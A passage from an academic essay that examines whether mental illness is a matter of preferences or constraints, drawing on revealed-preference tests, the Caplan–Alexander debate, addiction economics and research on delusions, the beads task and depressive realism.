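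| Shopper and week | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the bundle from the other week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, week 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 7 |
| Ruth, week 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | 4 |
| Tom, week 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Tom, week 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

Ruth passes. In the first week she could not have bought (1, 3) for what she spent, so that purchase doesn't show how she ranks the two bundles. In the second week she bought (1, 3) although (1, 2) was cheaper, so she prefers (1, 3). Tom fails, because each week he turned down the other bundle although it was cheaper. His first purchase shows that he prefers (1, 2) and his second that he prefers (2, 1), and no single ranking fits both.

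The general test also covers longer chains of purchases. Let pᵢ be the prices at which a shopper bought bundle xᵢ, and let pᵢ·x be what another bundle x would have cost at those prices. Her purchase reveals that she finds xᵢ at least as good as x if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·x, and better than x if pᵢ·xᵢ > pᵢ·x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of purchases ranks xᵢ at least as high as xⱼ, no purchase reveals that xⱼ is better than xᵢ. The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they all maximise a single well-behaved utility function, meaning one in which more is always better (Heufer and van Bruggen, 2016, *Afriat in the Lab*). *GARP for Kids* concludes that economists lose nothing by applying their standard models to anyone whose choices satisfy GARP.

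Consistent choice evidently does not depend on reflecting about what is worth wanting, since pigeons can manage it. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes an experiment with four pigeons that worked for food. Once each bird had settled into a routine, the experimenters halved its wage and gave it half its former income free, so that the old amount of work still brought in the old amount of food. If a bird worked more than before, it would get less food in total than the same work would have brought at the old wage, an option it had already turned down. A consistent bird would therefore work no more than it used to, and all four did so.

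The test can also be too easy. If a shopper's income changes but prices do not, she cannot fail as long as she spends everything she has. Passing is evidence of consistent preferences only when prices have changed enough that she could have contradicted herself.

### Szasz's view and Caplan's version of it

Szasz argued for more than forty years that mental illness is a myth. He accepted that people behave strangely and suffer, but held that a psychiatrist who diagnoses them is making an ethical judgement rather than a medical one. One of his arguments was that pathologists can see the damage syphilis does to the brain but had found no comparable mark of schizophrenia. He noted that psychiatrists had long been promising to find one, though he did not conclude that none existed. He also compared dissatisfaction with oneself to dissatisfaction with a television, which may be broken, as in bodily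 illness, or may be showing a programme the viewer dislikes. He thought "mental illness" was a name for conduct that somebody dislikes.

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, turned the television comparison into economics.

1. What a consumer does depends on her constraints, which limit what she can do, and on her preferences among the options that remain.
2. Physical disease tightens the constraints. Someone with flu who divides her day between walking and resting will cover fewer miles in each hour of walking, and may collapse after a few. Her preferences may change as well, but they need not.
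3. Most mental illness leaves the options as they were and changes what the person wants. An alcoholic has an unusually strong taste for drink over career and family. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes work and likes variety.
4. These preferences are rare, unpopular and costly, but they satisfy the axioms of choice. Caplan thinks that people with mental disorders usually have more definite and predictable rankings than average.
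5. So calling someone physically ill usually describes what she is able to do, while calling her mentally ill usually passes judgement on what she wants.

For doubtful cases, Caplan proposed a "gun-to-the-head test" to determine whether incentives alone can change what a person does. If a drinker stops when someone points a gun at him, he was able to stay sober all along and preferred to drink. Caplan says a condition passes the test when the threat makes no difference, as with paralysis or Alzheimer's disease. He admits that the test is less reliable in this direction, since a person might be able to change and still prefer to die. He also points to milder incentives. Users of hard drugs buy less when the price rises, and many heavy users will quit for a modest payment.

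Caplan extends the argument to delusions by proposing that people have preferences about what to believe. A woman who weighs evidence carefully at work may relax her standards for a religion or an ideology that gives her life meaning, and psychiatrists do not call her deluded. A lonely person who decides that the FBI is watching him may be doing the same thing, because the belief makes him feel important. Caplan's main example is the mathematician John Nash, who developed paranoid schizophrenia and thought himself a "Messianic godlike figure". Nash behaved more conventionally when he wanted to leave hospital, and he later compared rejecting delusional thoughts to dieting. Caplan argues that if a defect had forced Nash to see himself as godlike, he would have expected to free himself whenever he chose and would have seen no need to placate his doctors.

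Hallucinations are different, because a man looking at a computer cannot make himself see a blank wall, even under threat. Caplan therefore accepts that genuine hallucinations are constraints, like blindness. But he suspects that some people who report voices are describing their conscience or imagination, and he doubts that people who also have delusions can reliably report what they perceive.

Caplan expects critics to bring up genes and brain chemistry, and he replies that these underlie ordinary preferences too. If nuns had distinctive brain chemistry, that would not make being a nun an illness. His psychiatric critics can accept this point. The fourth step is much less secure. Caplan supports it mainly by noting that the diagnostic criteria for substance abuse do not include intransitive preferences, but a clinician listing warning signs has no reason to check for them. Someone would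 have to measure whether patients choose consistently.

### Whether responding to a threat rules out illness

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Caplan in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He compares Alice, who has ADHD and depression, with Bob, an executive training for a marathon who has caught flu. This week both go home early, cannot concentrate and lie in bed, although they would rather be working and exercising. Caplan attributes Alice's behaviour to her preferences and Bob's to a constraint, even though they are behaving in the same way. Alexander adds that the cause might also be the same, since on one theory depression is a misfiring of the immune response that makes people with infections rest.

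In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020), Caplan answered that flu affects both ability and desire. He had tested himself and could not bench-press as much when he was ill. Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) that nobody minds flu because of what it does to their bench press. He also gave examples in which Caplan's test counts everything that matters to the patient as a preference. Shingles can make a person itch terribly without any visible rash, but he could keep from scratching at gunpoint, so the test would count the itch as a preference for scratching. It would likewise count a migraine as a preference for dark rooms, because the sufferer would go to a loud, bright party if the alternative was death.

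These examples show that a person can be ill even if she could have done otherwise. A migraine is an illness because of the pain, which a threat does not relieve. Caplan counts hallucinations as constraints because nobody can stop perceiving on demand. Nobody can stop feeling anxious or despairing on demand either, so by his own reasoning an anxious or depressed person is also constrained. He can reply that what she does about her mood is still up to her. That may be so, but it concerns her responsibility for her actions and does not settle whether she is ill.

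Alexander returned to the subject in June 2023 with *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, in which he argues that constraints and preferences shade into each other. He imagines that he can run about five kilometres before he has to stop. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs a sixth, and he manages it. He manages a seventh the same way, and then, with his family's lives and a million dollars at stake, another hundred metres. He cannot run a further hundred. Caplan's test classes his trouble at 7.1 kilometres as a preference and at 7.2 as a constraint, although the second seems to be only a worse case of the first.

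Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib the same month, argued that the test rests on the unstated premise that whatever a person can do under mortal threat, she can do every day for the rest of her life. Some people eat compulsively because they lack leptin, a hormone that regulates hunger. Such a person might put down a doughnut at gunpoint, but that does not show she could resist her hunger for years without the threat.

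Caplan's point about delusions needs a separate answer because it depends on whether the belief itself responds to incentives. Alexander believes that Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but he would deny it to avoid a frightening treatment. Patients who stop talking about their delusions to get out of hospital may likewise still hold them. Caplan replies that a man who truly thought he was a god would not need to hide anything. This assumes that deluded people draw every conclusion that follows from their delusions, and many do not, like the patient who thought she was a queen but did not behave like one. Nash could have believed in his cosmic role and also known who could release him, so his concealment is good evidence that he could reason about means and ends but poor evidence that he could choose what to believe.

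Caplan's other evidence about delusions comes from token economies. *The Token Economy* describes how psychologists influenced by B. F. Skinner's research on rewards and behaviour devised these schemes for long-stay patients in American mental hospitals. Staff give patients tokens for looking after themselves, working or joining activities, and patients exchange the tokens for things they want. Caplan cites findings that such programmes reduce even delusional talk, and asks why anyone who believed himself all-powerful would bother with tokens. *A Review of Token Economy Treatment Programs for Psychiatric Inpatients* finds that they improved work, personal care and some psychotic behaviour, but criticises the design of many of the studies and notes that almost none looked at how tokens interacted with medication. When Baker, Hall and Hutchinson tried to isolate the effect of the tokens in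 *A token economy project with chronic schizophrenic patients*, they did not find that tokens were the critical ingredient, and patients' psychiatric condition deteriorated while the tokens were in use. Also, staff can hear only what a patient says, so less delusional talk does not show that he has changed his mind.

Some symptoms hardly respond to incentives. Alexander describes patients with formal thought disorder, whose sentences drift from topic to topic or follow rhymes instead of meaning. He told these patients he would be more likely to discharge them if they could speak coherently, but they still could not. He calls these trials informal, but they suggest that schizophrenia includes constraints even by Caplan's standard. Another of his patients kept screaming that powerful friends would have him killed, although Alexander had told him this was the worst way to get released. After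 two weeks on antipsychotic drugs, the man stopped, thanked Alexander, and kept taking the medication. If he had simply preferred his delusions, he probably would not have kept taking an unpleasant drug that removed them.

A patient who fails to respond to a threat does not settle the matter either. Alexander mentions psychotic people who attack armed police and keep going when the officers threaten to shoot. Caplan can say that they preferred to attack and die, since he has already granted that some people would rather die than change. But then a preference is compatible with both responding and not responding, so the test cannot show that the conduct was voluntary.

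### Desires a person would rather not have

Many patients want to be rid of the desires that Caplan describes as their preferences. According to Alexander, about 95% of psychiatric outpatients see a psychiatrist by choice. Caplan addresses such patients in *The Depression Preference*, a post on his blog Bet On It, by distinguishing preferences from meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Some people have a gene that makes coriander leaves taste unpleasant. They did not choose the gene and might gladly be rid of it, but they can still eat coriander and prefer not to. An alcoholic may wish he did not crave drink and still, given the craving, prefer drinking to family harmony. Caplan thinks such conflicts are normal, since almost everyone would like to be less lazy or more patient.

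Alexander accepts the distinction but thinks it undermines Caplan's conclusion. He calls the desires that people want to have "goals" and those they would rather not have "urges". He imagines a machine that beams into Caplan's head an urge to slap himself, so strong that he can never resist it. Caplan does not enjoy the slapping or approve of it, and he loses his job and his friends because of it. Everyone would agree that this is bad and that Caplan has good reason to find and destroy the machine. Alexander argues that the same is true of an infection that causes itching or a disorder that causes compulsive washing.

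He illustrates the conflict with made-up numbers. A man's wish to stay sober for his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug that reduces the craving lowers the urge to 180. Joining Alcoholics Anonymous raises the wish to stay sober to 120, and therapy and a warning from his boss raise it to 150. A large deposit that he will lose if he drinks and a book on self-control add 20 each. The wish is now 190 and the urge 180, so he stays sober. Some months later a friend dies, which raises the urge to 200, and he stops going to meetings, which lowers the wish to 170, so he relapses. On this model, threats and rewards work on an alcoholic despite his disorder because they strengthen his wish to stay sober. He can also be helpless in practice even though no single drink is impossible to refuse.

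Unwanted desires do not always produce inconsistent choices. If a man's urge to drink always has a strength of 200 and his wish for sobriety a strength of 100, his purchases can satisfy GARP. The test shows which desire wins, not which one he endorses. So even if Caplan is right that alcoholics choose consistently, their choices do not show whether they are getting what they endorse. An economist can add meta-preferences to the model, but can no longer infer a person's welfare from what he buys.

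Alexander admits that the distinction does not define illness either. Someone of normal weight who wants to look like a fashion model has an unwelcome urge to eat, but her hunger is not a disease. He excludes such cases partly through value judgements, including how much harm an urge does and how far it departs from normal.

Unwanted desires can also make choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a woman values an evening's drinking at 6 and a clear head the next morning at 10, but divides each value by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. The day before, the drinking is worth 6/2 = 3 to her and the clear head 10/3 = 3.3, so she plans to stay sober. When evening comes, the drinking is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so she drinks. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay would never reverse her plans merely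 because time had passed.

Caplan grants that hyperbolic discounting may fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but not the committed addict who only wants people to leave him alone. He also argues that stickK.com, where users stake money on keeping their resolutions, would have become a giant company if such conflicts mattered much in practice. But people who expect to keep their resolutions have no reason to pay for help in keeping them, so low demand may only reflect overconfidence.

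### Addiction as the test case

The preference model is strongest for addiction. Kagel and Battalio show data from a person who pressed a lever to earn alcoholic drinks, and who earned fewer as the number of presses per drink went up. University of Chicago economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built the best-known model of such behaviour in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They used "rational" to mean that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time.

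In a simplified version, a person's past use forms a stock S, part of which fades each day while the day's consumption c adds to it:

S(tomorrow) = (1 − δ) × S(today) + c(today)

Here δ is the share of the stock that fades. For example, if half the stock fades daily, someone who smokes ten cigarettes a day settles at a stock of twenty, losing ten and adding ten. A larger stock makes her worse off overall, through ill health and tolerance, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her compared with going without. Cigarettes are addictive for her if this second effect is strong enough that smoking more today leads her to smoke more tomorrow. She foresees all of this and discounts the future at a constant rate.

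In Becker and Murphy's model, strong addiction makes moderate use unstable. If a moderate smoker smokes a little less, her stock of past consumption falls, which weakens her desire and leads her to smoke even less. Smoking a little more can have the opposite effect, so small disturbances can lead to heavy use or to none. They used this to explain why people break strong addictions by stopping abruptly, and why anxiety and tension can trigger an addiction. An addict in the model may be miserable, but given her past use she expects to be more miserable if she stops.

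The theory predicts that addicts will respond to future prices, since an expected price rise makes it less attractive to build up a habit now. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy reported this pattern in American cigarette sales in 1994. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard method to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. Sales of these goods change slowly from year to year, which can make the method show foresight where there is none.

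Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found better evidence of foresight in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). Smokers cut down after a state had passed a tax increase but before it took effect. The paper also showed that a model in which smokers give too much weight to the present makes the same prediction. In Becker and Murphy's model, a tax harms a smoker if all it does is make her quit, but in the rival model the same tax can help her carry out her own plan to quit. So evidence that smokers look ahead does not show that they are following a plan they endorse.

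Trials that pay drug users to abstain come closer to Caplan's test. Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 415 stimulant users at eight American clinics to usual care, either alone or with the chance to win prizes for drug-free samples. About 19% of those offered prizes stayed abstinent for the full twelve weeks, compared with 5% of the others. Michael McDonell and colleagues (2013) tried a similar scheme with 176 outpatients who had a serious mental illness and stimulant dependence. All could earn rewards, but only one group had to be drug-free to get them. The odds of a drug-free sample were about 2.4 times as high in that group, but 42% of its members completed the treatment, compared with 65% of the others.

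These results rule out the idea that addicts take drugs by reflex, but they show much less about whether addiction is an illness. Four fifths of the people offered prizes in the first trial did not stay abstinent for twelve weeks, and a defender of Caplan can always say that the prizes were too small. Follow-up results do not distinguish between the models either. Meryl Ginley and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 trials and found that, typically about half a year after the payments ended, the odds of abstinence were still 1.22 times as high among people who had received them. Consumers with a fixed taste for drugs should mostly go back to them once the payments end, and so should Alexander's alcoholic, who has lost an incentive to abstain. The small lasting effect also fits Becker and Murphy's model, since the stock of past use would have shrunk in the meantime.

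### How consistent patients' choices are

The trials show that drug users respond to prices, but Caplan's fourth step is the stronger claim that people with mental disorders choose consistently. Testing this properly requires a record of everything a person buys. Heufer and van Bruggen restate Hal Varian's 1988 result that if researchers do not know how much of even one good a person bought, they can always find amounts of it that would make the purchases satisfy GARP. They also prove that laboratory experiments avoid this problem as long as prices and spending outside the laboratory stay the same. Before such experiments became common, psychiatric wards with token economies were among the few places where researchers could record all of a person's spending.

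In a 1973 paper, Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and colleagues tested consumer theory on a ward of long-term patients by varying the token prices of goods and recording what each patient bought. Purchases were largely consistent once the researchers allowed for small errors in the records. In *On Testing the Utility Hypothesis* (1997), Cox argued that a proper test needs complete records for each person and, according to Heufer and van Bruggen, pointed to the ward data for this purpose. Because patients worked for their tokens and could save them, he extended the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to cover work and savings as well as purchases.

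The ward study favours Caplan, since long-term patients in the 1970s were among the most severely ill people in psychiatric care. But it had no healthy comparison group facing the same prices. Among people in general, the share whose choices satisfy GARP has ranged from under a tenth to nearly everyone, depending on who takes part and how researchers run the test. The nearest comparison is a token economy that a Sydney hospital ran in 1973 to treat adults who stuttered but were not psychiatric patients. Çinar (1976) found that 23% of them violated revealed preference. Some inconsistency among patients on a ward is therefore not a sign of illness.

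In *Patients With Schizophrenia Demonstrate Inconsistent Preference Judgments for Affective and Nonaffective Stimuli* (2011), Gregory Strauss and colleagues had patients and healthy volunteers choose repeatedly between pairs of items to test whether their choices formed a consistent ranking. The patients contradicted themselves more often than the volunteers. They did so even with items that carried no emotional charge, which suggests that the difficulty lies at least partly in attention or memory, not only in how much patients enjoy things. At least for schizophrenia, this counts directly against Caplan's claim that people with mental disorders have unusually definite rankings, but it isn't evidence against his claim about alcoholism.

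Later work on other conditions shows that consistency and good judgement do not always go together. Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region involved in valuing options, violated GARP more than healthy people and more than people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. Daniel Burghart, Paul Glimcher and Stephanie Lazzaro tested drinkers in a bar for *An Expected Utility Maximizer Walks into a Bar...* (2013) and found that people well over the legal driving limit satisfied both GARP and the independence axiom about as often as sober people.

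All of these tests used ordinary goods, pictures or sums of money. Hardly anyone has tested patients' choices about the things their illness affects. A man who fears poison may choose consistently between magazines and cigarettes but change his mind every day about which food is safe. Or he may be perfectly consistent about food, always paying more for sealed packets.

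## Whether delusions are failures of reasoning

A man who always pays more for sealed packets because he fears poison can pass every test of consistent preference. Economists take his belief as given, and the means-end norm likewise applies only to how he acts on it. If he has reasoned badly, the mistake must be in how he formed the belief or why he still holds it.

### Illness as lost rationality

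Some philosophers define mental illness as a breakdown of rationality, which would mean that a fully rational person could not be mentally ill. Edwards (1981), in *Mental Health as Rational Autonomy*, described mental illness as an extreme and prolonged inability to know and deal with oneself and one's surroundings in a rational and autonomous way. He used "autonomy" to mean making one's own choices, managing one's own affairs and taking responsibility for one's life.

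He agreed with Szasz that psychiatrists had labelled people ill for conduct they merely disapproved of. Someone labelled ill could lose her job, her home and other people's trust, so he wanted a definition that few people would meet. But he thought Szasz had failed to see that some people in mental hospitals really were insane.

Edwards counted seven things as parts of rationality: choosing means likely to achieve one's ends, avoiding contradictions, holding factual beliefs that experience supports or at least does not plainly refute, being able to give reasons, thinking clearly, judging fairly, and having values that one would adopt if one were free, informed and impartial. He thought the test of values was too hard to apply and that nobody should use it in diagnosis. To count as mentally ill, a person need fall short in only a few of the other six, but must fall far short and for a long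 time. He compared a moment of confusion to a single sneeze, which is not enough to count as a respiratory disease.

Edwards also set aside most religious, political and philosophical beliefs, because it is unclear what it is rational to believe about them. A Christian Scientist who thinks a miracle has healed her broken bone is not ill if the X-ray no longer shows a fracture. If the fracture is still there and she insists that it has gone, a doctor may reasonably start to doubt her sanity. Hadfield is a harder case because his belief that the world would soon end was religious. For Edwards, it could be a sign of illness only through its effect on how Hadfield dealt with the people and facts around him, as when he tried to kill his son.

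### Whether irrational belief is necessary or sufficient for illness

Edwards defended his definition partly on moral grounds, so the fact that psychiatrists use the term more widely does not refute it. But the definition should at least fit the conditions that nearly everyone regards as illnesses, and some involve no irrational belief. The criteria for anxiety disorders and personality disorders do not require one. A man with a phobia may know that the spider in his bath is harmless, and many people who wash compulsively agree that the washing is pointless.

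Edwards could reply that these people have lost their autonomy because they cannot act on what they know. He described alcohol abuse this way, as a moral problem that becomes a disease once addiction has taken away much of the drinker's rational autonomy. But if loss of control is what makes them ill, someone could weigh all the evidence correctly and still be ill.

Irrational belief is not sufficient for delusion either, as the examples of racism and superstition showed. Bortolotti argues that such beliefs and delusions are continuous, meaning they do not differ in kind. She thinks delusions seem special mainly because they are rare and their content is strange. Both features depend on what other people in a society believe. A delusion can also seem less strange when we know more about the person. A woman's claim that an impostor has replaced her husband is easier to understand once we learn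 that she no longer feels anything when she sees him.

Critics answer that delusions are more severe and persistent than ordinary irrationality, or that deluded people have lost touch with reality in a way that prejudiced people have not. Bortolotti replies that many delusions come and go, while a prejudice may last a lifetime. She adds that a man who ignores all the evidence that women make good scientists has also lost touch with reality.

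*The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* (Bortolotti, 2014) describes a case suggesting that the difference in degree can be large. LT, a young woman, was convinced that a fellow student loved her and planned to marry her, although they had never spoken. She believed he was sending her messages through television, the colours of dresses and car number plates. On other subjects her conversation was coherent and sensible. Two and a half years after the delusion began, he agreed to talk to her by telephone and said that he had no intention of marrying her and could barely remember her. LT decided that her mother had arranged for a different man to call.

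A prejudiced man has usually learned his view from people around him, who help him explain away exceptions. Nobody had taught LT her belief, and to keep it she had to reject the word of the one person who knew the answer. This partly supports Edwards, whose definition covers only extreme failures. But she was sensible about everything else, which makes it doubtful that she had lost a general ability to weigh evidence.

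### Normal explanations of abnormal experiences

From the 1970s, the American psychologist Brendan Maher argued that people can develop delusions without losing any ability to reason. He held that a delusion is a normal explanation of an abnormal experience, and that patients reach it by the same kind of reasoning that scientists use to explain a surprising result.

The Capgras delusion is the usual example. When we see someone close to us, we normally recognise the face and also have a bodily response, which researchers can detect as a slight increase in sweating. This response is reduced in people with the Capgras delusion. A man with the condition sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife but does not feel to him like his wife, and the idea that she is a double explains both the resemblance and the missing feeling. If Maher is right, Locke was correct that mad people reason soundly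 from a wrong starting point, but that starting point is an experience.

Maher's account also raises a problem for Edwards, who wrote that rationality depends on how we know and not on what we know. By that standard, a man who draws a sensible conclusion from a misleading experience is rational. Yet Edwards also thought that lasting hallucinations and perceptual distortions contribute to irrationality, because they produce beliefs at odds with common experience. He did not explain which consideration should take priority when a patient has reasoned well from experiences that other people do not share.

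Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and Robyn Langdon replied to Maher that a strange experience is not enough to produce a delusion. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues, 2012) summarises Langdon and Coltheart's argument. Amputees often feel a missing limb but do not believe it is still there. Some people with brain damage have experiences very like those of deluded patients without becoming deluded. For example, damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe can remove the bodily response to familiar faces, but people with this damage do not accuse their families of being impostors.

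These philosophers and psychologists therefore proposed a two-factor theory. An abnormal experience, or a brain fault that causes one, explains where the idea comes from. An impaired ability to evaluate beliefs explains why the patient does not reject it. A man with only the abnormal experience might briefly think his wife had been replaced, then reflect that she remembers their wedding and that nobody would go to such trouble, and decide to see a doctor.

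A defender of Maher can question the comparisons. An amputee can look down and see that the leg is gone, whereas the Capgras patient can see nothing that would distinguish his wife from a perfect double. Sweating is also only an indirect sign of what someone feels, so people with frontal damage may not share the patient's experience at all. But the patient knows a great deal that makes the double unlikely, and the experience would have to be very strong evidence to outweigh that knowledge.

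The two-factor theory also need not treat the fault in evaluation as a lost ability. Bortolotti notes that a wish may distort how someone handles the evidence. BX was quadriplegic after a car accident, and his partner broke off contact with him. Within a year he had become certain that they had recently married. The belief faded at about the time he finished his physical rehabilitation and was ready to go home. If the need for comfort kept the belief going, BX may have been able to weigh the evidence all along but failed to do so on this one subject. But his brain was also recovering during those months, which could explain why the belief faded.

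### Whether patients can revise other beliefs

If the second fault is general, patients should also find it hard to give up ordinary mistakes. Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward tested this with pictures that appeared one fragment at a time. Early fragments of a mermaid might suggest a fish or a seal, and participants rated how plausible each interpretation was as the picture filled in. Patients with schizophrenia lowered their ratings of the wrong interpretations less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did. Psychologists call this a bias against disconfirmatory evidence.

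Kaliuzhna and colleagues point out that the same patients raised their ratings of the mermaid as much as everyone else did, so they were taking in the new evidence. With up to nine interpretations to rate at once, they may have paid less attention to the ones they had already rejected.

Kaliuzhna and colleagues asked 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people, similar in age and education, to give the years of 35 events, such as the death of Marilyn Monroe. Participants then saw another person's answer to each question and could change their own. In experiments like this one, healthy people typically move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. The patients moved further than the healthy group. Their average error fell from 30.4 years to 16.4, while the healthy group's fell from 28.2 to 15.8. The two groups were about equally confident in their first answers.

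This is good evidence that schizophrenia does not make people unable to change their minds or listen to others. It is weaker evidence about the height of a psychotic episode, because all the patients were clinically stable and taking medication, and two had no delusions at the time. The questions, such as when Marilyn Monroe died, also had no bearing on anyone's sense of safety. Patients are far less flexible about their delusions. When Freeman and colleagues asked 100 people with delusions whether anything else could explain the experiences behind those delusions, 76 could offer no alternative, 21 offered one and three offered two.

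### The beads task

Most research on reasoning in delusion has used a game. A researcher shows the participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The researcher then hides the jars, chooses one, and draws beads from it one at a time, putting each bead back. The participant says when she has seen enough to decide which jar the beads are coming from.

The right answer is easy to calculate. At the start the odds are even. Each red bead is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to come from the mainly red jar, and each blue bead shifts the odds back by the same factor. So after r red beads and b blue ones:

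odds on the mainly red jar = (85/15)^(r − b)

After one red bead, the odds are 5.7 to 1, a probability of 85%. After two, they are 32 to 1, or 97%, and after three, they are 182 to 1, or more than 99%.

In the first study of this kind, people with delusions drew fewer beads before deciding than healthy people or other patients did. Researchers named this tendency "jumping to conclusions", and many of them count any decision after one or two beads as an instance. That standard is harsh, because a participant who has drawn two red beads gains nothing from drawing just one more. Even if the next bead were blue, red would still be the better bet. She would have to see three blue beads in a row to change her answer, and planning to draw three more would raise her chance of being right only from 97% to about 98.5%. Stopping after a single bead loses more accuracy, since she would be right 85% of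 the time, compared with 94% if she drew three and went with the majority.

The result also depends on the proportions of beads in the jars. In *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?*, Mækelæ, Moritz and Pfuhl (2018) used lakes of black and white fish instead of jars. In one round, 80% of the fish in one lake and 20% in the other were black, so two black fish were 94% likely to have come from the first lake. In another round, the proportions were 80% and 50%, so that probability was only 72%, and it would be hasty to decide after two fish.

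Later studies suggest that the tendency is small. *Derationalizing Delusions* (Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson, 2020) cites meta-analyses in which patients with current delusions drew on average 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them. About 40% to 50% of patients showed no such bias. In a large study of people in their first episode of psychosis, general cognitive ability entirely accounted for the link between psychosis and hasty decisions.

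That finding can be read in two ways. Hasty decisions may have no specific link to delusions, since people with psychosis do somewhat worse on most cognitive tests, including this one. Alternatively, low cognitive ability may lead to delusions by making people hasty, in which case correcting for ability removes the effect being studied. Bell and colleagues give reasons to doubt the second reading. Cognitive performance is only weakly related to delusions among patients, and the vast majority of people with even severe cognitive difficulties, for example after a head injury, never develop delusions.

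Recent work has not settled whether the bias contributes to psychosis or only reflects general impairment. A 2025 review, *Active information sampling in health and disease*, describes the bias as a lasting trait that also appears in healthy people prone to delusional thinking, but notes that researchers have not followed such people long enough to learn whether it raises their risk of psychosis. *Evaluation of a brief online multi-index assessment for predicting increased psychotic-like experiences*, also from 2025, describes evidence for both views. The bias may also not be specific to delusions. According to *Psychotic‐Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder?*, a small earlier study found signs of it in people with borderline personality disorder, which affects mood and relationships.

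Measurement is part of the problem. Participants often misunderstand the instructions for the beads task, and *The Translation and Validation of the 18‐Item Davos Assessment of Cognitive Biases* reports that the task does not correlate with a questionnaire on jumping to conclusions and similar biases. People may therefore differ in how they interpret everyday events without differing in how many beads they draw.

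Mækelæ and colleagues found some support for this. Among 85 Norwegian students, those with more experiences resembling psychosis were no quicker to decide about the fish. They were more likely to rate impressive-sounding nonsense as profound (a correlation of 0.30) and to take figurative statements, such as that flowers want to bloom, literally (0.31). These modest correlations suggest that the relevant weakness may be a readiness to accept poor ideas, which a game with two clearly defined jars cannot detect.

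### Delusions as a social disorder

Bell and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the weak results, that researchers have been looking for the wrong fault. Tests of logic have found no general difficulty either when patients and healthy people with similar IQs are compared, and patients can usually reason well about everything except their delusions. Bell and colleagues think a model of delusion has to include damage to what they call coalitional cognition, the mental processes people use to win support, keep up alliances, and judge others' status and loyalties.

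Their first piece of evidence is that healthy people acquire beliefs as strange as delusions when the people around them hold them. Whole towns have believed that a phantom anaesthetist was gassing residents at night. Members of a small religious group wrapped themselves in white cloth to deflect an attack by electromagnetic waves. In a case of shared delusion, the parents of a man with amphetamine psychosis came to share his belief that someone had put listening devices in the bricks of their house. Most of these people were not ill. Mass panics usually die out within weeks as the community loses interest, and sharing the beliefs of a close group keeps a person on good terms with it. A delusion, by contrast, isolates the person who holds it and does not fade when everyone else disagrees.

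The second piece of evidence is the content of delusions. Persecutory delusions are by far the most common kind in psychosis outside mood disorders, and the persecutor is often a group of higher standing than the patient. Grandiose delusions raise the patient's rank, and erotomanic ones, like LT's, usually involve an admirer of higher status. A general fault in weighing evidence would not explain why so few deluded people have odd beliefs about subjects such as geology. Bell and colleagues add that the brain chemical dopamine plays a role in both delusions and social rank. This is weaker support, because the theory that faulty signals make trivial events seem important also relies on dopamine.

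The proposal explains the themes of delusions better than their fixity. Bell and colleagues admit that standard tests of social cognition barely predict delusions, but argue that those tests use isolated social cues instead of live groups. Patients in the advice experiment also gave more weight to other people's opinions than healthy participants did, so any loss of sensitivity to others cannot be general. Bell and colleagues predict difficulties mainly on the topic of the delusion, but had not yet tested this. Some delusions, such as the belief that insects are living under one's skin, have no obvious social content.

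A social fault may also be a fault of reasoning. What other people say is usually the best evidence anyone has about a distant event or a stranger's intentions. If LT could no longer judge whom to trust about her supposed fiancé, she was weighing testimony badly, whatever mental process had failed. Bell and colleagues have a strong case that delusions do not come from a broken general-purpose ability to reason. They would have a weaker case for calling delusions epistemically rational, and they instead describe them as epistemically irrational beliefs that are also socially harmful.

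### Whether depressed people judge more accurately

If delusions make people worse judges, depression has a reputation for making them better ones. In 1979 the American psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press or not press a button and then watch whether a green light came on. They defined a student's control over the light as the difference between two frequencies:

control = P(light, given a press) − P(light, given no press)

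If the light comes on in 75% of rounds whether or not a student presses the button, the student has no control over it. Students with few depressive symptoms tended to think they had some control, especially when the light came on often or earned them something. Depressed students judged their control accurately in all four experiments. The idea that depressed people see the world more accurately became known as depressive realism.

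Accuracy on this task does not prove good judgement, because someone who always answers "very little control" will be right whenever she has very little. She must also notice control when she has it. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), patients with major depression underestimated their control when they had some. When they had none, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but largely because they underestimated how often they had been rewarded.

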